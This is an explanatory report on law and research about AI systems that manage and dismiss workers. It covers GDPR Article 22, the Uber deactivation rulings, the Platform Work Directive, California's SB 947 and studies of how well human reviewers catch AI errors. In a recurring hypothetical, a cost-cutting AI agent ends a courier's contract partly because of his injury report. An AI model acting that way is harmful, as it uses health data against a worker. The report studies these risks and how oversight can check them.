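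She can avoid this by replaying the later steps with the same random draws as in the original run. The coin toss then has no effect, and the retrieval still lowers the average by ½. But in about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the information. The two halves of the formula then cancel out, so the outcome is ½ whatever the retrieval found, and the retrieval also appears to have no effect. In Marek's case, mistakes like these could lead an investigator to blame a harmless weather check or rule out the injury report.

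Two reasonable rules can also give different answers about which step was responsible. Mahale tested one rule that picks the last step that still affected the outcome and another that picks the step whose own contribution was largest. They chose different steps in 52 of 60 runs. For Marek, the first rule might pick the command that ended his contract, and the second might pick the search that found his injury report. Anyone who presents such an analysis to a court should therefore explain whether it identifies the last step that affected the outcome or the step that contributed most.

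Mahale concludes that a record must include the random draws, so that investigators can replay the steps properly. This would be hard for a courier firm that rents its model from a developer, since the draws happen on someone else's servers. If the developer has withdrawn that version of the model, the firm might not be able to repeat the whole decision. Mahale has not yet tested the method on a system in real use, so it is uncertain how often these problems would mislead an investigator.

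### What European law requires firms to record

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. High-risk systems include AI that employers use to hire, manage or dismiss people. The National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The duty is also vague. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to help people identify risks, monitor a product after its sale and monitor how it operates. Logs kept for these purposes are better suited to finding a faulty product than to explaining why one courier lost his contract. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must name the people who verified the results, but the article doesn't require this for systems that dismiss workers.

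An employer could therefore meet the recording duty with a log that would not help Marek much. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty and still be useless for human oversight, which the Act requires separately. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* considers ordinary system logs insufficient even for the recording duty when people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also show when authority passed between a person and the system, and who owned the final decision. At Andon Market, such a log would have had to include the offline conversations about lateness that Luna never saw.

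The duty will not cover some software. The Act's definition of AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs. A program that ends the contract of every courier who falls below a 90 per cent threshold set by a person probably does not meet this definition, although the courier still loses his work.

Mahale reads the Act's right to an explanation as having applied since 2 August 2026. If so, for 16 months employers may have to explain decisions even though the Act does not require them to keep the logs that could support the explanation. Other laws, such as data protection law, may still require some records.

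Once the duty applies, employers must keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Six months is a short time for detecting discrimination, which people often notice only when they compare many decisions over a long period. Employers can keep logs longer if they expect them to help their case, as far as data protection law allows, but they have a good reason to delete damaging logs as soon as the law permits.

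## The right to contest a decision and have a person take it

A firm could keep every log, give Marek a true explanation and still be wrong to dismiss him. In the first version of his case, software ended his contract because his on-time rate was 88 per cent and the minimum was 90. That explanation is accurate, but it covers only the information the software used. Marek may know that he rode for most of the week with an injured wrist, or that the police had closed a bridge on his route. Contesting the decision lets him tell the firm.

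Sometimes the missing fact is already in the firm's files. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that correctly counts an employee's absences from her time cards but wrongly reports her as chronically absent, when her file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer could discover this without speaking to her, but if no file records the closed bridge, someone has to ask Marek about it.

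The right to contest a decision is separate from the right to have a person take it, because a person can decide without hearing the worker, and a firm can accept an objection that no person reads. To contest a dismissal effectively, a worker has to learn of it promptly, know roughly why it happened and reach someone who can reverse it before the worker runs out of money. Existing laws guarantee some of these conditions, but rarely all of them.

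### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article protects self-employed people as well as employees. It applies to any kind of program, so it covers a fixed 90 per cent rule, which probably falls outside the AI Act.

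The word "solely" is the hardest part of the article to apply. Marek's case is fairly clear, because nobody at the firm considered him individually. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a firm can't avoid the article by having an employee routinely approve whatever the software produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

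Ending someone's contract clearly has a significant effect on them. It is less clear whether software has such an effect when it offers a courier slightly worse jobs every day. No single offer matters much, but over a year they may cost him more than a short suspension would. De Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, has published details of a collective claim that raises this question. The foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the ride.

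An employer may automate a significant decision under any of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Consent is a weak basis at work, because people who fear for their jobs can't easily refuse. The contract exception covers only "necessary" decisions, and the authorities read that word narrowly. A decision is not necessary if the firm could reach the same goal in a less intrusive way. Marek's firm could have asked a supervisor to look at his case, so its decision would probably fail this test.

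If an employer relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the worker obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply only to automated decisions. If a supervisor actually decided to dismiss Marek, Article 22 would give him no right to contest the decision, even if she never heard his side. He would have to rely on ordinary employment law, which offers a self-employed courier very little protection.

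Even when an exception allows a fully automated decision, Article 22 bars the decision from relying on sensitive data, including health data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. This would help Marek if the cost-cutting agent had dismissed him because of his injury report. He would not have to prove that anyone meant to punish him, but he would need evidence that the agent had used the report.

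### Human involvement that was only symbolic

Courts have had to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. The leading European example is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2023 ruling on three linked cases that drivers brought against Uber and its competitor Ola. Some of the drivers had received a notice that Uber had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Nobody at Uber had spoken to them first, and they lost a significant part of their income.

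Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to the law firm De Clercq's summary of the first ruling, from 2021. The lower court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

The appeal court disagreed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it found that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first, temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

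The court found that Uber had failed to prove that the team's work made a difference, not that the team never looked at the files. A company therefore has to keep evidence of what its reviewers do. The court also treated the lack of any conversation with the driver as a sign that no person had really made the decision. That inference seems right in fraud cases, where a detour that looks dishonest on a map may have an innocent explanation that only the driver knows. It would be too strict as a general test, since a reviewer can sometimes find an error from the file alone.

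The court ordered Uber to give drivers the personal data behind the deactivations so they could check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, adds that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Among other things, the drivers in the Ola case had asked about a score that estimated how likely each driver was to commit fraud. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that across the three cases the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about how the algorithms worked.

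The drivers had asked for information, so winning did not restore their accounts. In October 2023, two and a half years after the first ruling, a court found that Uber had still not fully complied, and penalties of €584,000 had built up. In 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. But Uber had not appeared, so the court heard only the drivers' version of events.

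Regulators can act when individual drivers can't afford to. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. It handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found that no human took part when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

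Uber plans to appeal. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claim that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. An appeal may settle the dispute over what Uber did between 2018 and 2022. For other employers, how the regulator treated temporary suspensions will probably matter more. If that treatment survives the appeal, a firm cannot let software suspend a driver at night and wait until morning for a person to review the case, unless one of the exceptions applies.

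### When another company supplies the score

A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from a vendor. The vendor could claim it only supplied a number, and the firm could claim its manager made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar arrangement in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, saying that its methods were a trade secret and that its customers made the decisions.

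The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Otherwise the borrower would have nobody to ask about the score, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would say that it had decided nothing. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban in principle that applies whether or not the person objects, so Marek would not have to tell his firm in advance that he wanted a human to decide.

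Suppose a vendor scores every courier's reliability and the depot manager ends the contract of anyone who scores below 40. By the same reasoning, the vendor would be making an automated decision and would owe Marek an explanation. The judgment doesn't settle how closely the manager must follow the scores for this to apply. She is probably deciding for herself if she ignores a third of them after reading the files, but probably not if she has departed from them only twice in a year, although much would depend on why she agreed with the rest. The Workday case raises a similar question.

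In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could instead tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result.

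This helps people contest a decision because it shows them which facts are worth disputing. If reruns of Marek's case showed that he would usually have kept his contract without the injury report, the firm could tell him so without revealing any of its code, and he would know what to complain about.

If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the Court requires it to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two interests. But the right to this explanation comes from a GDPR provision on automated decisions, so a firm with real human involvement in its decisions may have to explain less.

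### Decisions that platforms must leave to people

Much of the argument about "solely" does not arise under the Platform Work Directive. The directive applies to digital labour platforms. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes these as services that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. Courier apps fit this description, as do many platforms for cleaning or translation. The rules on automated decisions protect everyone who works through a platform, including the genuinely self-employed.

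The Directive separates the decisions that a person must take from those that a person must review if the worker asks:

- **A person must take** any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful.
- **The platform must explain and, on request, review** any significant decision that an automated system took or supported, including decisions about pay, working time and access to jobs.

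Because of the word "supported", the worker can demand a review even if a human made the original decision, which closes a gap in Article 22. The platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. If the platform restricts, suspends or ends an account, or refuses to pay for work already done, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

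The Directive also addresses reviewers' fear of disagreeing with the system. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their software who have the competence, training and authority to override it, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules do not guarantee that reviewers will think carefully about each case, but they remove an obvious reason to keep quiet.

Most workers cannot yet use these rights. Only four countries (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) met the Directive's deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had found that eight countries,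 including Germany, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had admitted it would be late.

The European Commission can take governments to court if they are late in implementing the Directive, and the court can fine them. This may take years. Germany paid €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. In the meantime, a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

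Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, sees a serious risk that the Czech Republic will use the new law as a "Trojan horse" to weaken older protections for workers, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The delays worried her less, because several of the late countries had recently held elections or would soon hold them.

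### California's law against dismissal by software alone

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it becomes operative on 1 July 2027. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

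The employee must receive a written notice saying that the employer relied primarily on software, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact for more information. She can also ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used.

The law does not apply to employees whose collective agreement explicitly waives it, as long as the agreement also sets their working conditions and protects them from algorithmic management. It also exempts some work on aircraft, national security, space and defence, where federal law or a federal contract makes the software necessary.

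Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He called it "overly broad", according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, and objected that employers would have to give notices about even the most harmless tools. He also thought that its limits on customer ratings might stop firms from rewarding good workers. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) differs from the new law in several ways:

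| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before the firm uses the software | At least 30 days, with a list of systems in use | None |
| What the reviewer examines | The output and any other relevant information | The system's own data or other supporting information |
| What happens if the reviewer disagrees | No explicit rule | The employer may not use the output |
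| What data the worker can get | A copy of the latest 12 months | A description |
| Customer ratings | Could not be the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Who must prove compliance | No special rule | The employer, once someone shows that it used the software |

The new law is therefore stronger in that the reviewer can block the software's conclusion and the employer has to prove that it followed the rules. But SB 7 would have required the reviewer to collect any other relevant information, whereas SB 947 lets her use only the data the software used. She could confirm from the delivery records that Marek's rate was 88 per cent without learning about the bridge.

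SB 947 requires a human to confirm a decision but doesn't give the employee a right to contest it by stating her case or appealing. The reviewer can choose whether to interview witnesses. The contact person must be able to provide information, but the law doesn't require that person to reconsider anything.

Enforcement could be weak too. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is $500 per violation, which would barely affect a large company that dismissed a few people unlawfully. The law does not expressly let employees sue on their own behalf, although another California statute may allow them to claim the penalties on the state's behalf.

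The law also does not change the usual American rule that an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as it does not have an unlawful one. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the software's output, a manager may still dismiss the employee for another reason or for no reason.

### Britain and the EU consider a looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with new provisions, which have been in force since February 2026. Companies may now generally let software make significant decisions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The older restrictions still largely apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

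The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a purely symbolic review should not count as involvement. But a symbolic review has much smaller consequences for a British firm than for an EU one. The British firm has to offer the safeguards, while the EU firm may have made a decision that the law forbids. The change also means that a worker gets human review only if he asks for it, after he has already lost his work.

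The EU may move part of the way in the same direction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend Article 22 among many other rules. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. That would remove Marek's best argument against the contract exception, although he would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

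Supporters can say this makes the law clearer, since a person could in principle make almost any decision. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful simply because a company has built its business around it. Her objection seems especially strong at work, where the employer designs the business and the worker accepts whatever contract the employer offers.

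Even if the Digital Omnibus weakened GDPR rights, the Platform Work Directive would still require a person to make any decision to end a courier's contract. But Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns that weaker GDPR rights could leave platform workers with fewer ways to get the evidence they need to use the Directive.

The proposal is not yet law, so the current Article 22 still applies. The EU's governments agreed their position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has adopted its own position.

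### One dismissal in different places

Suppose that software ends Marek's contract overnight because of his on-time rate, and that none of the exceptions for consent or special laws applies. His rights depend heavily on where he works and what kind of contract he has:

| Where Marek works | Could software alone end his contract? | What he could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Platform courier in Italy | No, a person must decide | Get written reasons that day and demand a review within two weeks |
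| Self-employed courier in Germany | Probably not, under Article 22 | Demand an explanation, complain to the data protection authority or sue |
| Courier in Britain | Yes | Respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| Employee in California, from July 2027 | No, a person must corroborate it | Ask for a description of his data and complain to the Labor Commissioner |
| Independent contractor in California | SB 947 would not stop it | Perhaps use the state's privacy rules |

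The last row is important because app couriers in California are usually independent contractors. Privacy regulations that apply to automated employment decisions there from January 2027 may help some of them. The regulations generally require larger companies to let people opt out of a fully automated decision or appeal it to a human who can overturn it. This could help a dismissed contractor more than the No Robo Bosses Act.

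Ordinary employment law sometimes gives better protection than any rule about software. If Marek were an employee in Germany, his dismissal through an app would be invalid because German law requires a signed paper notice. His employer would also have to hear the works council first, if the firm had one. In Britain, an employee with enough service could claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal would normally expect the employer to have held a meeting and offered an appeal. Parliament and the courts developed these protections with human managers in mind, but they also apply to decisions made by software, mainly because they do not depend on who or what took the decision.

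If the agent had dismissed Marek because of his injury report, the restrictions on health data would help him in both Britain and the EU. In California, employers may not use software to predict that a worker will exercise legal rights and then act against him for it. This rule might not apply here, because the agent predicted only that injured couriers would be late. The employer would still have to obey the ordinary laws against retaliation.

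### What human decisions cost

Uber's figures suggest that the cost of human review, which employers object to, can be modest. Uber says it deactivated 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021. Spending two hours on each case would have taken 252 hours, or a little over six weeks for one full-time employee. Reviewing suspensions for suspected fraud would cost more, because they are presumably much more common. But a driver accused of fraud also has more to explain, and a firm that wrongly suspends many people saves money at their expense.

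A better objection is that requiring a person to decide causes delay. If a passenger reports that a driver has threatened her, the company should immediately stop him from accepting rides, and software can do that faster than a person. The Platform Work Directive makes no general exception for such cases, so platforms need staff on duty whenever they may have to suspend someone. Large platforms can manage this, but it is harder for small ones. Lawmakers could allow a short automatic suspension where someone may be in danger, as long as a person reviews it within a day and the driver receives his usual pay in the meantime.

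Employers can also argue that people make worse decisions than software. In *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged part of this argument, describing systems that find patterns and make decisions at a scale no person could match, but it also warned that using them without proper oversight is dangerous. A tired supervisor who sees only the data the software has already used may well make its decisions worse, though how often reviewers catch errors is an empirical question. Employers therefore have a good argument against reviews that only look at the same figures again, which SB 947 permits. Their argument is much weaker when the worker can add facts, because even an excellent system cannot take account of a closed bridge that is missing from its data.

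Many workers' advocates think individual rights are not enough, even with good reviewers. A courier who has just lost his income may not know the law and cannot see whether the same thing happened to others. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that EU digital law is moving responsibility away from unions and other collective bodies and towards individual organisations, which makes decisions harder to question in time to prevent harm. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by letting workers' representatives request reviews on a worker's behalf.

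The French complaint that led to Uber's fine supports these advocates' argument. More than 170 drivers complained together through a human rights association in 2020, and regulators had the power to investigate records that no single driver could have obtained. The fine came six years later, and the drivers who lost their accounts will receive none of it.

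## Whether human review catches mistakes

The laws that entitle workers to a human decision or review are based on the assumption that a person who looks at an AI's decision will often notice when it is wrong. Many employers make the same assumption. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. Researchers have tested the assumption many times, with mostly discouraging results.

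### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a night supervisor at Marek's firm has to approve each dismissal before it takes effect. Her review is worth having only if she has all of the following:

- **Information.** She needs to see more than the figures the software used, including Marek's injury report and his own account of the week.
- **Time.** She needs long enough to read the file and, if something looks odd, to phone him.
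- **Competence.** She needs to know what a courier's work is like and how the software tends to go wrong.
- **Authority.** She must be able to stop the dismissal herself.
- **No penalty for disagreeing.** If the firm judges her by her speed, or treats every reversal as a problem, she will learn to approve.

A human reviewer needs the time, authority and information to correct the system, and having one of these does not make up for lacking another. Full authority does not help a supervisor whose screen does not show the injury report. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, argues that having a human in the process shows little unless that person has all three.

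Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers part of this list. Developers must design high-risk systems, including AI managers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article expressly mentions time or protects a reviewer who disagrees, as the Platform Work Directive does. For AI managers, the amendment that postponed the Act's recording duty also postponed both articles to December 2027.

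*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) objects that such rules set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision. Knowing about automation bias, for example, does not remove it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations even when given an explanation of how it worked.

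It would therefore make sense to test reviewers as well as software. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs validation like any other. A courier firm could do this cheaply by slipping a few dismissals it knows are wrong into the supervisor's queue and counting how many she stops. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

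### What earlier research found

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

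Some of the people he describes trusted the software too much. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions made the opposite mistake. They frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that review works. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, overriding many of their software's errors.

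Green also argues that if an agency wants people to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is convincing when the software is bad at its task, but less convincing when the software lacks a fact that nobody could have listed in advance, such as the closed bridge on Marek's route. Green would say that software that cannot account for everything relevant should not be used, but that would rule out nearly all algorithmic management, including systems that are right far more often than the managers they replaced.

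A broader test is whether people and AI decide better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small.

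The average hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from the same set of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
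| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are worse at it tend to overrule the AI in the wrong cases. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although designers often rely on both.

If this holds for management, a reviewer who looks at the same figures as the software will become less useful as the software improves, and may eventually do harm. Some workplace evidence supports this. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test, in which managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. But in most of the experiments above, people chose between fixed options and could not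 seek more information. A supervisor who can ring Marek may have information that the software lacks, which would put her in the same position as the people who were good at identifying birds.

### Recruiters, lenders and biased advice

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

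In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that professionals followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

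The reviewers rejected much of the machine's useful advice, but its bias still affected their decisions. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, which is reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, which is following it uncritically.

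In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to be told when to override the AI and whether their past decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. This seems sensible, because it is hard to improve at a task without learning the results.

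People in an American experiment followed the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people recruited online four minutes to pick three of five job candidates. Four of the five were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. With no advice or neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only white candidates for a well-paid job, a participant's chance of picking mostly white candidates rose to about 90 per cent. When it recommended only non-white candidates, participants were just as likely to pick mostly non-white candidates.

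The results for moderate bias are more worrying, because the researchers based it on the bias of real language models. For well-paid jobs, the simulated AI favoured white candidates 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by them, and chose very differently when it favoured non-white candidates for these jobs. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

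However, the participants had no reason to resist the AI, because the candidates were equally qualified and following it was a harmless way to break a tie in any single case. The discrimination appears only across many choices, so a recruiter who reads one application at a time cannot see it. This is probably the most important limit on reviewing decisions individually, since even a perfectly attentive reviewer could approve a thousand rejections that are each defensible but together amount to discrimination.

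The two experiments also suggest why some reviewers follow AI more than others. The European professionals had stated their own preferences beforehand, had money at stake and saw real differences between applicants. Green cites evidence that people use an algorithm better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A firm could hide the AI's recommendation until the supervisor has written down her own view, though each review would take longer.

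### Checking an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to review than a score because a mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of a computer-using agent. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A firm that judged the interface only by whether its reviewers liked it would therefore have overestimated how much it improved their accuracy.

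*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A supervisor who confirms that Marek's on-time rate was 88 per cent is running a generic check. The figure is correct, but checking it cannot show that the agent dismissed him because of his injury.

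The same paper describes two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the cases for the first system and 29.6 per cent for the second, probably because the second was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful. An employer choosing an AI manager should therefore ask both how often it is right and how well it identifies its doubtful decisions.

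Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes the longer they do the job. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn that people lose skills they no longer use, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. A supervisor who used to manage couriers may be an excellent reviewer in her first year, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's decisions may have no independent idea of what a fair dismissal looks like. Careless approvals could also make the agent worse if its developer uses them as training data. Mitchell and colleagues' work is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from writing, programming and older kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how quickly a manager's judgement would decline.

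*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for using artificial checking tasks or being purely conceptual. The criticism also applies to the evidence here, because none of these experiments measured how often supervisors at a real firm stop an AI manager's wrongful dismissals. Firms that have such figures have little reason to publish them if they are bad.

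### Reviewing 4,000 decisions a day

Even a good reviewer has time to check only a limited number of decisions. Suppose an AI manager at a large courier firm makes 4,000 decisions a day about shifts, pay, warnings and contracts, and 2 per cent of them, or 80, are wrong. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision can check 96 in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 per cent of the total. If she picks them at random, they will include about two errors. If she notices 60 per cent of the errors in the decisions she checks, she will catch about one a day and leave about 79 uncorrected.

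Sixty per cent may be too high, since people miss rare things more often than common ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed it about 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained it, and about 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did.

The firm would need about 42 reviewers to check everything. They would catch 48 of the 80 errors, but they would also reverse some of the 3,920 correct decisions. If f is the share of correct decisions they wrongly reverse, the net number of errors they remove each day is:

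0.6 × 80 − f × 3,920

This falls to zero when f is about 1.2 per cent, which means the reviewers wrongly reverse about one correct decision in 80. At that rate, the firm would make as many errors as before and also have to pay 42 reviewers. Judges and hiring managers often overrule good advice, so a rate that high is plausible.

The figures change completely if people review the decisions that workers contest. Suppose half of the workers with a wrong decision complain, which makes 40 complaints, and 56 others complain about decisions that were correct. One reviewer could still look at all 96 in a day:

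| What people review | Decisions | Reviewers | Errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 96 | 1 | About 2 | About 1 |
| Everything | 4,000 | 42 | 80 | 48 |
| Contested decisions, 5 minutes each | 96 | 1 | 40 | 24 |
| Contested decisions, 30 minutes each | 96 | 6 | 40 | At least 24 |

The same person now catches about 20 times as many errors, because the workers have already done most of the searching. She would do more harm than good only if she wrongly reversed more than 40 per cent of the correct decisions she sees. With half an hour for each case, she could also speak to the worker and would presumably notice more.

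Reviewing complaints only works if workers know about a decision and dare to contest it. If only a tenth of those with a wrong decision complained, and there were still 96 complaints, the reviewer would catch about five errors. That is still several times as many as reviewing a random sample would catch, but errors affecting some groups would be caught much less often than others. Rejected applicants often don't know that anything went wrong, and a courier on a temporary visa may not want to draw attention to himself.

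Some mistakes also matter more than others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that having people approve every action of an agent on a long task is impossible by construction, and recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. Suppose 20 of the 4,000 decisions end somebody's contract. Two or three reviewers could spend an hour on each of them before it took effect. If these decisions are wrong as often as the rest, the reviewers would prevent only about one wrongful dismissal every four days. That is a lot of work to prevent so few errors, but losing his income harms a courier far more than getting a bad shift.

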